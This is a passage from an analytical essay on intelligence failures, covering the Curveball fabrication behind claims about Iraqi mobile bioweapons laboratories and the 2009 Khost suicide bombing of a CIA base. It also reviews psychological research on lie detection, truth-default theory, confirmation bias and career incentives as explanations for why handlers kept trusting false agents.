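A much stronger warning, unrelated to his character, came in 2001, when two foreign services noticed that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trucks used. CIA analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite images. They had some basis for this, since information from 1998 suggested that the Iraqis had once broken part of the wall and rebuilt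 it.

We can calculate how strong that explanation had to be. Suppose an analyst thinks the story is 70% likely to be true. He expects a 10% chance that images would show a wall blocking the route if the story is true, and a 60% chance if it is invented. Seeing the wall should then lower his confidence in the story to 28%. To stay 70% sure, he has to believe that a wall would be just as likely if the laboratories were real as if they were invented.

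The analysts treated failed searches the same way. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless UN searches for the mobile units showed that "they are well hidden". Iraq had hidden weapons work before 1991, so this was possible. But finding a laboratory would have strengthened the case, so failing to find one should have weakened it at least a little.

### One source becomes several

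The American assessments grew firmer although Curveball's information did not change. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claims to "a single source" and said it could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysis centre, WINPAC, judged that Iraq continued to produce at least three such agents. A year later the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

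The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories, but about 100 reports came from Curveball and the other sources had supplied one each. The estimate also called him "credible", which its drafters apparently meant only as a comment on the engineering. It did not mention that no American agency had been able to question him or that the Germans found him hard to handle. His reports affected other judgements too. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) quotes the inquiry's findings, in which one analyst said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about its biological ones.

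One of the supporting sources was a known fabricator. He was a former Iraqi major introduced to the DIA by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In early 2002 he said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was lying, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so. But it didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it. To know that the report was discredited, an analyst had to recognise from the text that it came from the major and remember the notice. By July his claim was back in finished intelligence.

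A proper recall might not have been enough, either. According to a note in the Commission's report, the October estimate took the major's claim from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. Even if the agencies had withdrawn their own report, the article would still have looked like a separate source.

Powell also cited the major in his UN speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the draft, but did not realise that the passage came from the major. Of the other two supporting sources, one withdrew his claim in October 2003, and the CIA later discovered that the other had not been the direct source of the information credited to him.

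The apparent agreement between the reports doesn't seem to have been planned, as it might have been if they had come from a paper mill selling to several services. The exile group put forward at least two fabricators, but the CIA found no evidence that it had coached Curveball. UN inspectors had been looking for mobile laboratories for years, so two people who wanted to be believed could easily have invented them separately.

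### What Drumheller said and McLaughlin remembered

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington and asked if the CIA could see Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a breakdown and was probably a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked.

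Drumheller says he passed the warning to his superiors, his own staff and WINPAC. At the time he thought it was "no big deal", because he could not imagine that Curveball was the main source for the claim about mobile laboratories. The estimate's reference to multiple sources would have encouraged that mistake. Several people at the CIA knew about Curveball's problems but did not realize how important he was, while others said they knew he was important but had not known about the serious doubts.

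On 19 December Drumheller's group chief argued with a WINPAC analyst in front of an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. The group chief pointed out that Curveball's information had improved noticeably over time and fallen off after he got permission to stay in Germany. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and that she had confirmed much of them on the internet. According to someone Drogin and Goetz interviewed, the group chief retorted that Curveball had got his information there too. The assistant trusted the analyst's knowledge of the case, and his written summary played down the doubts, though it did mention that the Germans might be downgrading their own view of Curveball.

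Drumheller received a draft of Powell's speech in late January 2003. He says he crossed out the Curveball material and went to see McLaughlin. He recalls McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the Commission that he remembered no such meeting, that Drumheller had never told him Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he would not have allowed the material into the speech if anyone had expressed doubts about it. McLaughlin did remember asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances.

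Drumheller's group chief and James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, both recalled Drumheller telling them about his conversation with McLaughlin. Their accounts make it more likely that the conversation took place, though both knew of it only from him. The surviving documents are less clear. On 3 February McLaughlin's assistant asked for the latest on Curveball's whereabouts, because statements by Curveball or press reports about his credibility might cause trouble, so McLaughlin's office knew there was a risk. But Drumheller's email to the assistant that day, as the Commission quotes it, does not call Curveball a fabricator. It says only that the Germans could not vouch for the information and that Curveball might not have had direct access.

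McLaughlin also argued in his defence that somebody should have turned the lunchtime warning into a formal notice at once. He had a point, although the German had made that hard by promising to deny what he said. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It noted that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up through the agency. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, and it doesn't require either man to have lied.

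The night before Powell's speech, George Tenet, the CIA's director, called Drumheller to ask for a phone number. Drumheller says he made a last attempt to raise the problems with the German reporting, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet agrees that he called but says they did not discuss Curveball. Powell had not heard about any of these doubts when he spoke on 5 February.

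### The Germans' version

Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had always warned the Americans that Curveball's information was unproven. One said they were shocked to hear Powell use it. President Bush had spoken of "first-hand witnesses" and at least seven mobile factories, but the Germans said Curveball had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so.

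Their private doubts are well supported. On 27 January a CIA station reported that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very carefully before using it. But the BND continued to support him officially. On 20 December it had again refused to let the CIA meet him, but in the same reply it agreed that Washington could use his information publicly if it protected the source. If the BND had seriously believed he was inventing things, it could have refused that too.

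The two services also reassured each other, because each thought the other had better evidence and neither could see all of it. The Germans say the Americans kept telling them that three or four other sources had confirmed the story. When the BND supervisor watched Powell's speech, he assumed the Americans must have much more evidence from satellites and special forces. At the CIA, Curveball's supporters could point to the Germans' official confidence in him.

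### The wall was still there

UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf for three and a half hours within days of the speech. Drogin and Goetz date the visit to 8 February, the Commission to the 9th. The warehouse had no doors where Curveball said trucks drove in and out, and the wall was solid and about six feet high. Samples from the building showed no trace of germ weapons. On 7 March Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that there was no evidence of mobile production facilities. The invasion began about two weeks later.

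When troops found two trailers full of equipment in the spring, Curveball briefly seemed to have been right. The CIA showed him photographs of the trailers, and he picked out parts like those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. His picking out the parts was no evidence for his story, because he already knew what his questioners hoped to find.

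Simple checks exposed Curveball. That summer and autumn, a CIA analyst whom Drogin and Goetz call Jerry, formerly one of his strongest supporters, led a team in Baghdad that interviewed 60 of Curveball's relatives, friends and colleagues. His personnel file showed that he had come last in his engineering class, not first, and that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year his secret work supposedly began. The people he had named as the programme's designers had never heard of him. Travel records later confirmed that he had been abroad during the 1998 accident.

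Jerry returned to Washington to argue that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of making waves and being biased, and he had to leave WINPAC. A colleague who wanted to reassess the claims about chemical weapons also had to leave. Managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leadership and to the administration. They also didn't want to disown Curveball before anyone from the CIA had questioned him, which was a more respectable reason to wait.

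The Commission blamed poor management and found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. In *You Can't Handle the Truth*, Cirincione (2005) argued that the removal of the two analysts contradicted this finding. He also asked why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. Managers did protect a politically important claim by removing the analysts, but they did so after the invasion, so the removals don't show what shaped the estimate. His question about earlier estimates has less force for biological weapons, because WINPAC had dropped much of its caution on them by October 2001. The change of mood after the attacks of 11 September may still have contributed to that shift, and Cirincione was right that the inquiry did not examine what the White House had done with the intelligence.

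The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004, although several senior BND officers had threatened to resign over the decision. The Los Angeles Times dates the interview to May, the month the CIA withdrew his reports. A CIA officer fluent in German showed him the satellite images and asked about the wall. He mumbled, suggested that someone had doctored the pictures, and eventually stopped answering, but he did not confess.

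In February 2011, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, the man behind the codename Curveball, told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up. He said he had seen a chance to help bring down Saddam Hussein's regime and was proud of taking it. The CIA had concluded that he lied to get asylum, and the order of events fits that better. He told the BND about the trucks only after he had applied for asylum with a different story, and he lost interest in helping once he had been granted asylum. By 2011 he also had an obvious reason to prefer the political explanation. He may well have hated the regime too, but in early 2000 he could hardly have expected a story told at a German refugee centre to start a war.

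## Why was the Khost bomber trusted?

Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who was supposedly spying on al-Qaeda in Pakistan. His reports held up when the CIA checked them, unlike Curveball's story, which proved false once CIA officers could check it in Iraq. The agency came to value al-Balawi so highly that its officers let him onto their base at Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, without a search. On 30 December 2009 he blew himself up there and killed nine other people.

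### A long shot from Amman

Balawi worked at a clinic in a refugee camp in Jordan. He also wrote for extremist websites under the name Abu Dujana al-Khorasani, praising al-Qaeda and calling for martyrdom. Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost* (2019) says American intelligence reportedly told Jordan who Khorasani was.

Jordan's General Intelligence Department (GID) arrested him in January 2009 and questioned him for three days. The Washington Post's *In Afghanistan attack, CIA fell victim to miscalculations about informant* reports that GID officers threatened him with prison and the end of his medical career, and hinted at trouble for his family. They offered to clear his record if he went to Pakistan and infiltrated radical groups there, and he agreed. His handler was Captain Sharif Ali bin Zeid, a cousin of Jordan's king.

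The Week's *The last word* also reports a different version from a Jordanian official, who said that Balawi e-mailed the GID months after his detention with information that helped it stop attacks on Jordan. In that version Balawi was a volunteer, which should have made the GID warier of him. But Jordan had a reason to play down its role in recruiting him, and the Post's account has more sources.

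Garber, reviewing Joby Warrick's book *The Triple Agent* under the same title in the CIA's journal, considers it a glaring omission that Warrick never explains why bin Zeid thought Balawi was worth trying. The closest Warrick comes to an explanation is that the two services were trying "dozens of long shots" in the hope that one would reach al-Qaeda's leaders. In the PBS NewsHour interview *Real-life thriller explores al-Qaida triple agent's CIA infiltration, bombing*, Warrick said the CIA paid Balawi's airfare and a little setup money and did not expect much from him.

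This was a reasonable gamble, because the services stood to lose very little if Balawi failed. They had little need to ask many questions about him when he left for Pakistan in March 2009. By the autumn he had become one of the CIA's most promising sources, and nobody had gone back to ask them. A proper check might have turned up several things that Warrick's book reports. Balawi had tried to join the insurgency in Iraq, and he and his future wife had attended meetings of a radical group in Turkey with ties to al-Qaeda. They had named their first daughter after a Palestinian hijacker.

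### What the CIA could check

For months Balawi sent bin Zeid information about lower-ranking members of al-Qaeda. A senior official quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. saw a path to Qaeda chiefs before bombing* said the information had "checked out". According to a former official quoted in Newsday's *CIA bomber coerced to work for Jordan spy agency*, it led to missile strikes that killed a number of al-Qaeda leaders.

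In the autumn the bomber sent a video of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a close aide to Osama bin Laden. In November he e-mailed that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His account of Zawahiri's medical history matched what the CIA had collected over the years.

The CIA could therefore confirm that his reports on junior members were accurate, that he had met Atiyah, and that he or someone helping him knew about Zawahiri's health. It could not confirm that he had met Zawahiri, and officials quoted in *Reconstructing the CIA Bombing* (Smith, Tate and Rivero, 2010) later questioned whether that meeting took place.

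This was good evidence of Balawi's identity and access, and it practically ruled out a fabricator like Curveball, who could not have filmed himself with bin Laden's aide. But al-Qaeda could supply a video, a medical history and the names of junior members more easily than any spy could steal them, so the evidence was almost no help in determining which side controlled him.

The bomber kept posting anti-American essays from Pakistan, and American officials thought this strengthened his cover. They later conceded that he had meant what he wrote. Both a genuine infiltrator and a loyal member of al-Qaeda would have posted such essays, so the essays could not show which he was.

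The speed of Balawi's rise was more revealing. Former Jordanian officers told the Post that al-Qaeda tested newcomers for a long time and was especially suspicious of Jordanians, because the GID had often tried to plant agents. To use invented figures, suppose a handler thinks there is a 20% chance that Balawi is still loyal to al-Qaeda. A genuine infiltrator has a 1% chance of becoming Zawahiri's doctor within eight months, and there is a 20% chance that al-Qaeda would have a loyal man claim he had done so. Balawi's e-mail claiming this should then raise the handler's estimate of the chance that he is loyal to al-Qaeda to 83%. His fame as Khorasani might have helped a genuine infiltrator rise too, but even if it raised the 1% to 5%, the estimate should still be 50%.

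Officials in both countries concluded that Balawi had never intended to work for them. It is less clear when al-Qaeda began directing him. A former American officer called him a dangle, but a Taliban official said that Balawi approached al-Qaeda's men himself and they were suspicious of him at first. If so, he was more like the agents in Begoum's article who go to the enemy of their own accord, except that he was on the enemy's side all along. This is why Warrick calls him a triple agent.

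The accurate reports seem to have been feed material, and al-Qaeda apparently sacrificed its own members to provide them. It needed Balawi to be believed only until his first meeting with the CIA, whereas a double agent normally has to be kept supplied for years. A handler might still reasonably doubt that any organisation would sacrifice its members just to place a double agent.

### Jordan's word for him

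The CIA took over managing Balawi in the second half of 2009, though bin Zeid remained his contact. No American had ever met him, and the agency never put him through a formal counterintelligence check. Garber cites three reasons for this from Warrick's book: the CIA was busy with two wars, an allied service had recruited Balawi, and policymakers were eager for a blow against al-Qaeda.

An American official later gave these reasons for believing in Balawi: he had extremist credentials and access to senior figures, a sound partner service thought it had turned him, and his information had been independently verified. The official added that "you don't trust the guy, either".

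The CIA's reasons for trusting Balawi overlapped. The GID had become convinced of his change of heart partly as the relationship went on, so its confidence rested partly on the same reports that impressed the CIA. If the CIA treated the reports and the GID's confidence as separate evidence, it counted the reports twice. The GID's only additional evidence was how Balawi had behaved in detention. He was questioned there for three days under threat, and a man in that position will agree to almost anything.

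The GID was also divided about him. A few officers argued that it had all been too easy, but bin Zeid prevailed. As with Curveball, the partner service's official confidence reached the Americans more readily than its private doubts. An analyst in Amman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan* said that Jordan, which depends heavily on American aid, has to earn it by proving its value as a partner. That would have given the GID little reason to play down its best source.

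### The warning that stopped in Jordan

One of those doubts did reach the CIA about three weeks before the bombing, when a Jordanian intelligence officer told a CIA officer in Jordan that Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda. Balawi had repeatedly asked CIA officers to visit him in Miram Shah, an al-Qaeda stronghold in Pakistan, and the Jordanians feared he was luring them into an ambush.

The CIA officer did not tell his superiors or the base at Khost about the warning. He thought it might be part of a power struggle inside the GID, and the Jordanian had given him no specific evidence. Balawi's requests were also weak evidence by themselves, since a genuine spy might well be afraid to be seen crossing the border to an American base. But the warning could have been right even if the Jordanian wanted to damage a rival. If the officer had passed it on with his reasons for doubting it, people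 who knew the rest of the case could have judged it.

Darren LaBonte, bin Zeid's CIA counterpart and friend in Amman, thought that Balawi was "too good to be true". He worried that too many people were involved, that the case was moving too quickly and that Balawi was dictating the terms. The danger of a double agent was also real. After the bombing, CIA sources told the columnist David Ignatius that two of al-Qaeda's allies in Afghanistan had run double-agent operations over the previous year, according to an excerpt from his article in Small Wars Journal.

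Warrick describes a robust argument between Khost and Washington over how to handle Balawi. They decided they needed to meet him, and officials briefed President Obama about the meeting in advance.

### The meeting

Balawi eventually gave up on meeting in Miram Shah and agreed to come to Khost. This should have given the CIA a great advantage, because at its own base it could search him, question him and control who came near him. London, by contrast, had dropped its agents onto fields the Germans had chosen, and Skorzeny had sent his men into Soviet territory.

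The meeting was also meant to test Balawi. Warrick says the CIA wanted to judge in person whether he was telling the truth, and to equip him to lead it to Zawahiri. Yet its officers prepared for his arrival as if he had already passed. The CIA's second-ranking officer in Afghanistan travelled to Khost for the meeting. Bin Zeid advised everyone to come out and greet Balawi out of respect for his importance, and the officers had a birthday cake ready for him.

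After intelligence officers had waited about ten days, an Afghan driver brought the bomber from the border on the afternoon of 30 December. The car passed through three layers of security, and nobody searched him. More than a dozen officers were standing outside the building where they planned to question him.

The Associated Press (2010) reported the CIA's later account of what followed. Security officers approached the car to search Balawi, but he slid across the back seat and got out on the far side. He began speaking in Arabic and reached under his robe. The guards drew their guns, and he set off the bomb. The car shielded most of the CIA employees on the other side and probably saved some of them.

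The bomb killed Balawi and nine others: five CIA officers, two CIA security contractors, bin Zeid and the driver. It wounded six other CIA officers. The CIA's *Message from the Director* names the seven Americans killed as Harold Brown, Elizabeth Hanson, Darren LaBonte, Jennifer Matthews, Dane Paresi, Scott Roberson and Jeremy Wise. Matthews was the base chief.

### Why nobody searched him at the gate

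The officers had one good reason to hurry Balawi past the guards at the gate. They feared the Taliban had spies there, and if he was genuine, a guard who saw his face could get him killed. But they could have searched him and still protected his identity by choosing carefully who did it and where. Warrick notes that CIA officers often search an informant as soon as he gets into the car. They could have sent one trusted man to search Balawi on the road, or behind a wall well away from everyone else.

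The other reason was that CIA officers trusted him. Leon Panetta, the agency's director, later said they had eased the normal procedures because they considered Balawi a reliable source.

The decision to search Balawi should have depended very little on how reliable he seemed. A search finds a bomb just as well if every earlier judgement about the agent was wrong. Even a loyal agent is worth searching, because someone may have threatened him or hidden a microphone in his clothes. If the officers at Khost were 98% sure of Balawi, and thought he would bring a bomb if they were wrong, they should have expected one in fifty such meetings to end in an explosion. A search would have taken a few minutes and might have offended him.

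A source's value is, if anything, a reason for more precaution. The CIA's leading al-Qaeda experts and a senior officer from Kabul stood near Balawi's car because of his importance. A minor informant would have met one or two people, who would probably have searched him. If a service relaxes its searches for anyone who supplies good enough information, an enemy can get an attacker past the guards by supplying it, as al-Qaeda did with the names of some of its junior members.

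### Poor tradecraft or a failing system?

Panetta at first rejected the criticism. In a newspaper article that January, *The CIA is proud to be on the front lines* (2010), he compared talk of "poor tradecraft" to blaming Marines' deaths in a firefight on poor fighting skills. He wrote that no one had ignored the hazards, and that security officers had been about to search Balawi "a distance away from other intelligence personnel".

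People evidently stood too close to Balawi. Robert Baer, a former CIA officer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA director defends agency after Afghanistan suicide blast*, pointed out that the pellets in suicide bombs travel far, and that you do not search a man in the open with people close by. Another former officer said that Balawi had been "heralded as a superstar asset" and that making such a visitor feel welcome is good, but that going out to meet him was bad tradecraft.

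By October Panetta had changed his position. In a message to CIA staff, printed in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010), he said an agency task force had found that Balawi "was not fully vetted and that sufficient security precautions were not taken". The task force blamed failures of communication, documentation and management in several parts of the agency, and the drive to disrupt al-Qaeda. Mazzetti (2010), in *Officer Failed to Warn C.I.A. Before Attack*, adds that the review criticised the lack of war-zone experience at the base and a murky chain of command, with branches of the CIA competing for control of the operation.

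Panetta approved 23 recommendations, including a board of senior officers to review staffing and security in the most dangerous areas, a group of veterans to help with critical operations, more training, and a team inside the Counterterrorism Center to vet its riskiest and most promising agents. Thomas Pickering, a former ambassador, and Charles Allen, a former senior CIA officer, conducted an independent study at Panetta's request and agreed with the task force. Allen told VOA (*CIA Faults Lax Security for Afghan Base Attack*, 2010) that there had been counterintelligence warning signs "probably from the outset", and that neither headquarters nor the field had followed them up.

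The failure to search Balawi before he reached the crowd seems to have mattered more than the failures in vetting him, although Panetta wrote that each of the failures had played an important role and "none was more important than the others". Better vetting might have exposed Balawi, but a skilled deceiver can get through it. A search by one guard at a safe distance would have kept him away from the crowd whatever the vetting had missed. Charles Faddis, a former CIA operations officer, made a similar point when he told VOA that the officers had bypassed "very basic procedures" that had existed for a long time.

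The CIA's review held no individual or group responsible, partly because some of those at fault had died. Ignatius objected in *A Case Study In Accountability* (The Washington Post, 2013). The Marine Corps had just dismissed two generals for failing to protect an airfield in Afghanistan, and he thought the CIA should have treated its commanders the same way. An American official replied that the Marine inquiry had found serious errors of judgement by commanders, while the CIA's had found failures throughout the system.

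Much of the public criticism focused on Matthews, an expert on al-Qaeda with little experience of running agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs, mistakes converge as CIA promises reform* (2010) reports that Baer said she was "always meant to sit behind a desk" and that a CIA spokesman called this offensive and wrong. But others had appointed her, and Warrick's account of the review says her superiors in Kabul and at headquarters supported the way she ran the meeting. Ignatius's argument is stronger against them than against her. The unclear chain of command makes it harder to say who should have ordered a search, but the senior officers above the base were responsible for keeping it clear.

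## Why do handlers and their services go on believing?

The CIA wanted to meet Balawi at Khost partly to judge in person whether he was telling the truth. Psychologists have tested this skill for decades and found that most people have very little of it.

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 published and unpublished studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 speakers, each for about a minute. Usually half of the statements were lies. On average, people judged 54% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

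Experience did not help much. The judges included 2,842 people whose jobs exposed them to lies, such as detectives, psychiatrists and auditors. These professionals did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Groups that caught more lies generally also rejected more truths, so they were probably more suspicious rather than more perceptive.

A handler who never sees his agent may be less handicapped in detecting lies than he imagines. People who watched a speaker on silent video were right about half the time when judging whether he was lying, and those who only read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker. People are also more inclined to believe someone they are talking to. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Bond and DePaulo found that people talking to the speaker believed about 62% of what they heard, while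 people watching someone else's conversation believed about 56%. The people in the conversation were no more accurate. People are reluctant to call a statement a lie when they are dealing with the person who made it, because that means calling him a liar.

Research has also found that lies are harder to spot when the liar has had time to prepare, as an enemy deception staff usually has. People who badly want to be believed tend to look dishonest even when telling the truth, so a frightened but genuine agent could make a worse impression than a calm double.

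The judges in these experiments had to decide on the spot, while a handler has months and can look for other evidence. People who describe how they discovered a real lie usually mention physical evidence or a third party, and say the discovery took days, weeks or months. The 54% figure is a good reason not to trust an impression of an agent, but it can't explain why London disregarded missing security checks or why CIA analysts explained away a wall.

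### Honesty as the default

Communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people miss so many lies because they normally presume that what they hear is honest, and often don't consider deception until something makes them suspicious. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he argues that this habit is useful because most communication is honest and people could not communicate efficiently if they had to check everything.

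Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) collected reports of 116,366 lies from 632 people over 91 days. Lying made up 7% of their communication, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Someone who believed everything these people said would have been right about 93% of the time.

Laboratory tests, with their equal numbers of truths and lies, therefore make trust look worse than it is in ordinary life. Levine and a colleague, Hee Sun Park, put the relationship into a formula:

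*overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)*

With Bond and DePaulo's figures, accuracy is 54% when half of the statements are lies and 60% when only 7% are. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the prediction by varying the proportion of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the proportion of truths increased. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or already knew the speaker.

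In intelligence work, trust can be wrong more often than it is right. By the spring of 1945, an Abwehr officer who trusted all his surviving radio agents in France would have been wrong about more than 80% of them. He would also have had trouble learning from the mistake, because most of what a controlled agent sends may be true. The deception concerns who chooses the messages, so a handler who checks each message can find nearly all of them accurate and trust the agent more.

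Questioning an agent can make this worse. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear a speaker being questioned are more likely to believe the answers but no better at telling whether they are true. A service that sends an agent a few routine questions may feel safer without having learned anything. Levine has also found that well-chosen questions do improve accuracy, so the danger is in treating any questioning as a test.

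Levine says researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims, though his own collaborators did much of the testing. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) offers a rival explanation, in which people are "adaptive lie detectors" who use whatever information they have. When they can learn little from a speaker's behaviour, they rely on what they know about the situation, including how often people in it lie. Levine and Street agree in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, although Levine's describes an unexamined presumption and Street's describes something close to Bayes' rule.

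A handler who never considered that his agent might be under enemy control needs a prompt to consider it, while one who considered it but underestimated the odds needs better figures. Trusting by default explains how many cases began better than it explains why they lasted so long. In most of them someone became suspicious, and some handlers, including those in F Section, argued about the agent for weeks before deciding to trust him.

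### Why suspicion fades

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied analysts' mistakes, gave part of the explanation in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). People fit new information into the picture they already have, most easily when it arrives a little at a time. A handler usually gets an agent's reports one at a time and can explain away each odd one. Someone who reads the whole file at once may notice a pattern, as Antelme did with the messages from Norman's radio.

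People also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they believe. Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed 8, 10, 12, which also fitted the actual rule, that the numbers had to increase. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, because the others had not tried enough sets that their own guess ruled out.

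The CIA's check of Zhomov's predictions had the same weakness, since they would have come true whichever side he was on.

Heuer thought deceivers had a large advantage because it is much easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change it. He also warned analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they see no evidence of it, since a competent deceiver would hide it. This advice is sound, but an analyst who takes it too far can never rule out deception.

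A belief can survive even after people learn that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to pick out the genuine suicide note from each of 25 pairs. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10. They then explained that they had set the scores in advance, regardless of the students' answers. The students given high scores still rated their own performance higher than those given low scores rated theirs.

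Heuer applied this to clandestine sources. An analyst who learns that a source is under hostile control can keep his conclusions by deciding that the information was true anyway, or by doubting the report that exposed the source. But services can also keep using discredited information without anyone being attached to it. An analyst could have repeated the Iraqi major's claim about mobile laboratories because he had missed the fabrication notice.

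Money and effort already spent on a case may also keep it going. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, sold theatre season tickets at three prices, assigned to buyers at random. Those who paid the full $15 went to an average of 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, while those given a $2 or $7 discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, found only weak and inconsistent signs of the effect in a computer game about digging for treasure.

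The sunk-cost fallacy is the least secure of the individual explanations, and it is hard to distinguish from good sense. An agent who took five years to place would take years to replace, so a service should be slow to drop him if he may be genuine. Gehlen's remark that Scherhorn's rescue had become a matter of prestige is better evidence of the fallacy, because prestige had no bearing on whether the camp existed.

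### What an officer gains by believing

Paul Redmond, who later became the CIA's chief of counterintelligence, blamed career incentives as well as psychology. Orleans quotes his complaint about officers who refused to believe that an agent might be a fabricator or under hostile control, "particularly when promotions were involved". Redmond traced the problem partly to a reaction in the mid-1970s against an earlier period of extreme suspicion. Orleans adds another cause, the desire for a spectacular success, which officers called "the hunger".

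Suppose, to use invented figures, that an officer privately thinks there is a 30% chance that his prize recruit is under enemy control. If he says so, he will probably lose the credit for the recruitment. If he keeps quiet, he suffers only if the agent is controlled and somebody proves it before the officer moves to another job. If a controlled agent has a 20% chance of being exposed in that time, the officer's own risk is 6%, while his service still faces the full 30% risk that the agent is controlled. This can bias even an honest officer, because he has to judge ambiguous evidence and one conclusion is much better for him.

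The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the handler judge the agent, which the Abwehr largely failed to do. But the reviewer also needs to know the work. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, writes from his experience in the CIA that the agency fills too many counterintelligence posts with people on short assignments. He thinks it takes one to five years to gain a working knowledge of such a job, and many leave before they know their subject in depth.

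Experienced people can also share a mistaken belief. Ehrman heard early in his career that running double agents was a waste of effort because the CIA's job was to collect information, not give it away. He repeated this in a 2009 article and says he failed to question it for 30 years. He concluded that a good double-agent operation could be devastating only after studying more cases, many with the CIA as the victim. An officer who thinks such operations are seldom worthwhile will probably underestimate how often an enemy attempts them.

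### When each person has only part of the evidence

Secrecy protects agents, but it can divide the evidence against them among several people. Suppose three people each know one suspicious fact about an agent, and each fact is three times as likely if he is controlled as if he is not. If they start with a 10% estimate that he is controlled, each should raise it to 25%, which may not seem enough to stop a valuable case. If the facts are independent and one person knows all three, his estimate should be 75%. Before Khost, a CIA officer in Jordan kept one such warning to himself, and in the Curveball case Drumheller heard serious doubts without knowing how much depended on the source.

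Leaders often add to the problem by asking for information that almost no genuine source can get. Suppose a service has 95 honest sources and five false ones. If 2% of the honest sources can answer the question and four of the false ones also offer an answer, the service will get about two honest answers and four false ones, so about two-thirds of the answers will be false. An answer to such a question therefore deserves more suspicion than an ordinary report, but it may get less because leaders want it to be true.

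Withdrawing a report becomes embarrassing once leaders have used it, because the officer has to admit the mistake to every reader, and some of them may have repeated the claim in public. He can always wait for more evidence instead, as the managers who defended Curveball did after the invasion. Waiting can be reasonable for a week or two, but the officer loses nothing by it, and readers go on relying on the report.

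### Were the successful cases any different?

All these explanations come from studying failures, which is a poor way to find causes. Almost every service rewards recruitment, keeps secrets and faces impatient leaders. If those conditions are just as common when a service runs genuine agents, they don't explain why it trusted a false one.

The CIA's Soviet division offers a rough comparison. It ran the dozen or more genuine agents whom Ames betrayed in 1985, and two years later it accepted Zhomov. Its officers wanted promotion and worked in secret in both periods, so neither condition alone can distinguish false agents from genuine ones. Career pressure better explains why officers defend a doubtful agent than why they accept him. Zhomov's case fits even that explanation awkwardly, because Gerber and Redmond, who first decided to run him, were suspicious from the start.

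Ehrman describes a successful operation for contrast. American intelligence, with help from a Russian source, watched Russian "illegals" (spies living in the United States under false identities) for more than a decade. Analysts with years of experience in Russian counterintelligence worked on the operation from the beginning. It ended with the arrest of all the illegals, and the CIA got its source out of Russia. Ehrman believes similar experts could have prevented or reduced the CIA's losses in other cases. He may be right, but he reviewed those cases from the inside, and readers can't check them. He also doesn't count the operations that succeeded without such experts or failed despite them.

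Comparisons between people who had similar evidence suggest that better judgements were possible at the time. In the Netherlands, SIS acted on a missing security check, while SOE excused the same omission under much the same conditions. De Bruyne and his British colleague heard the same story from two escaped prisoners and reached opposite conclusions. However, historians tend to remember the doubters who were right, and seldom record an officer who wrongly suspected a good agent and lost the argument.

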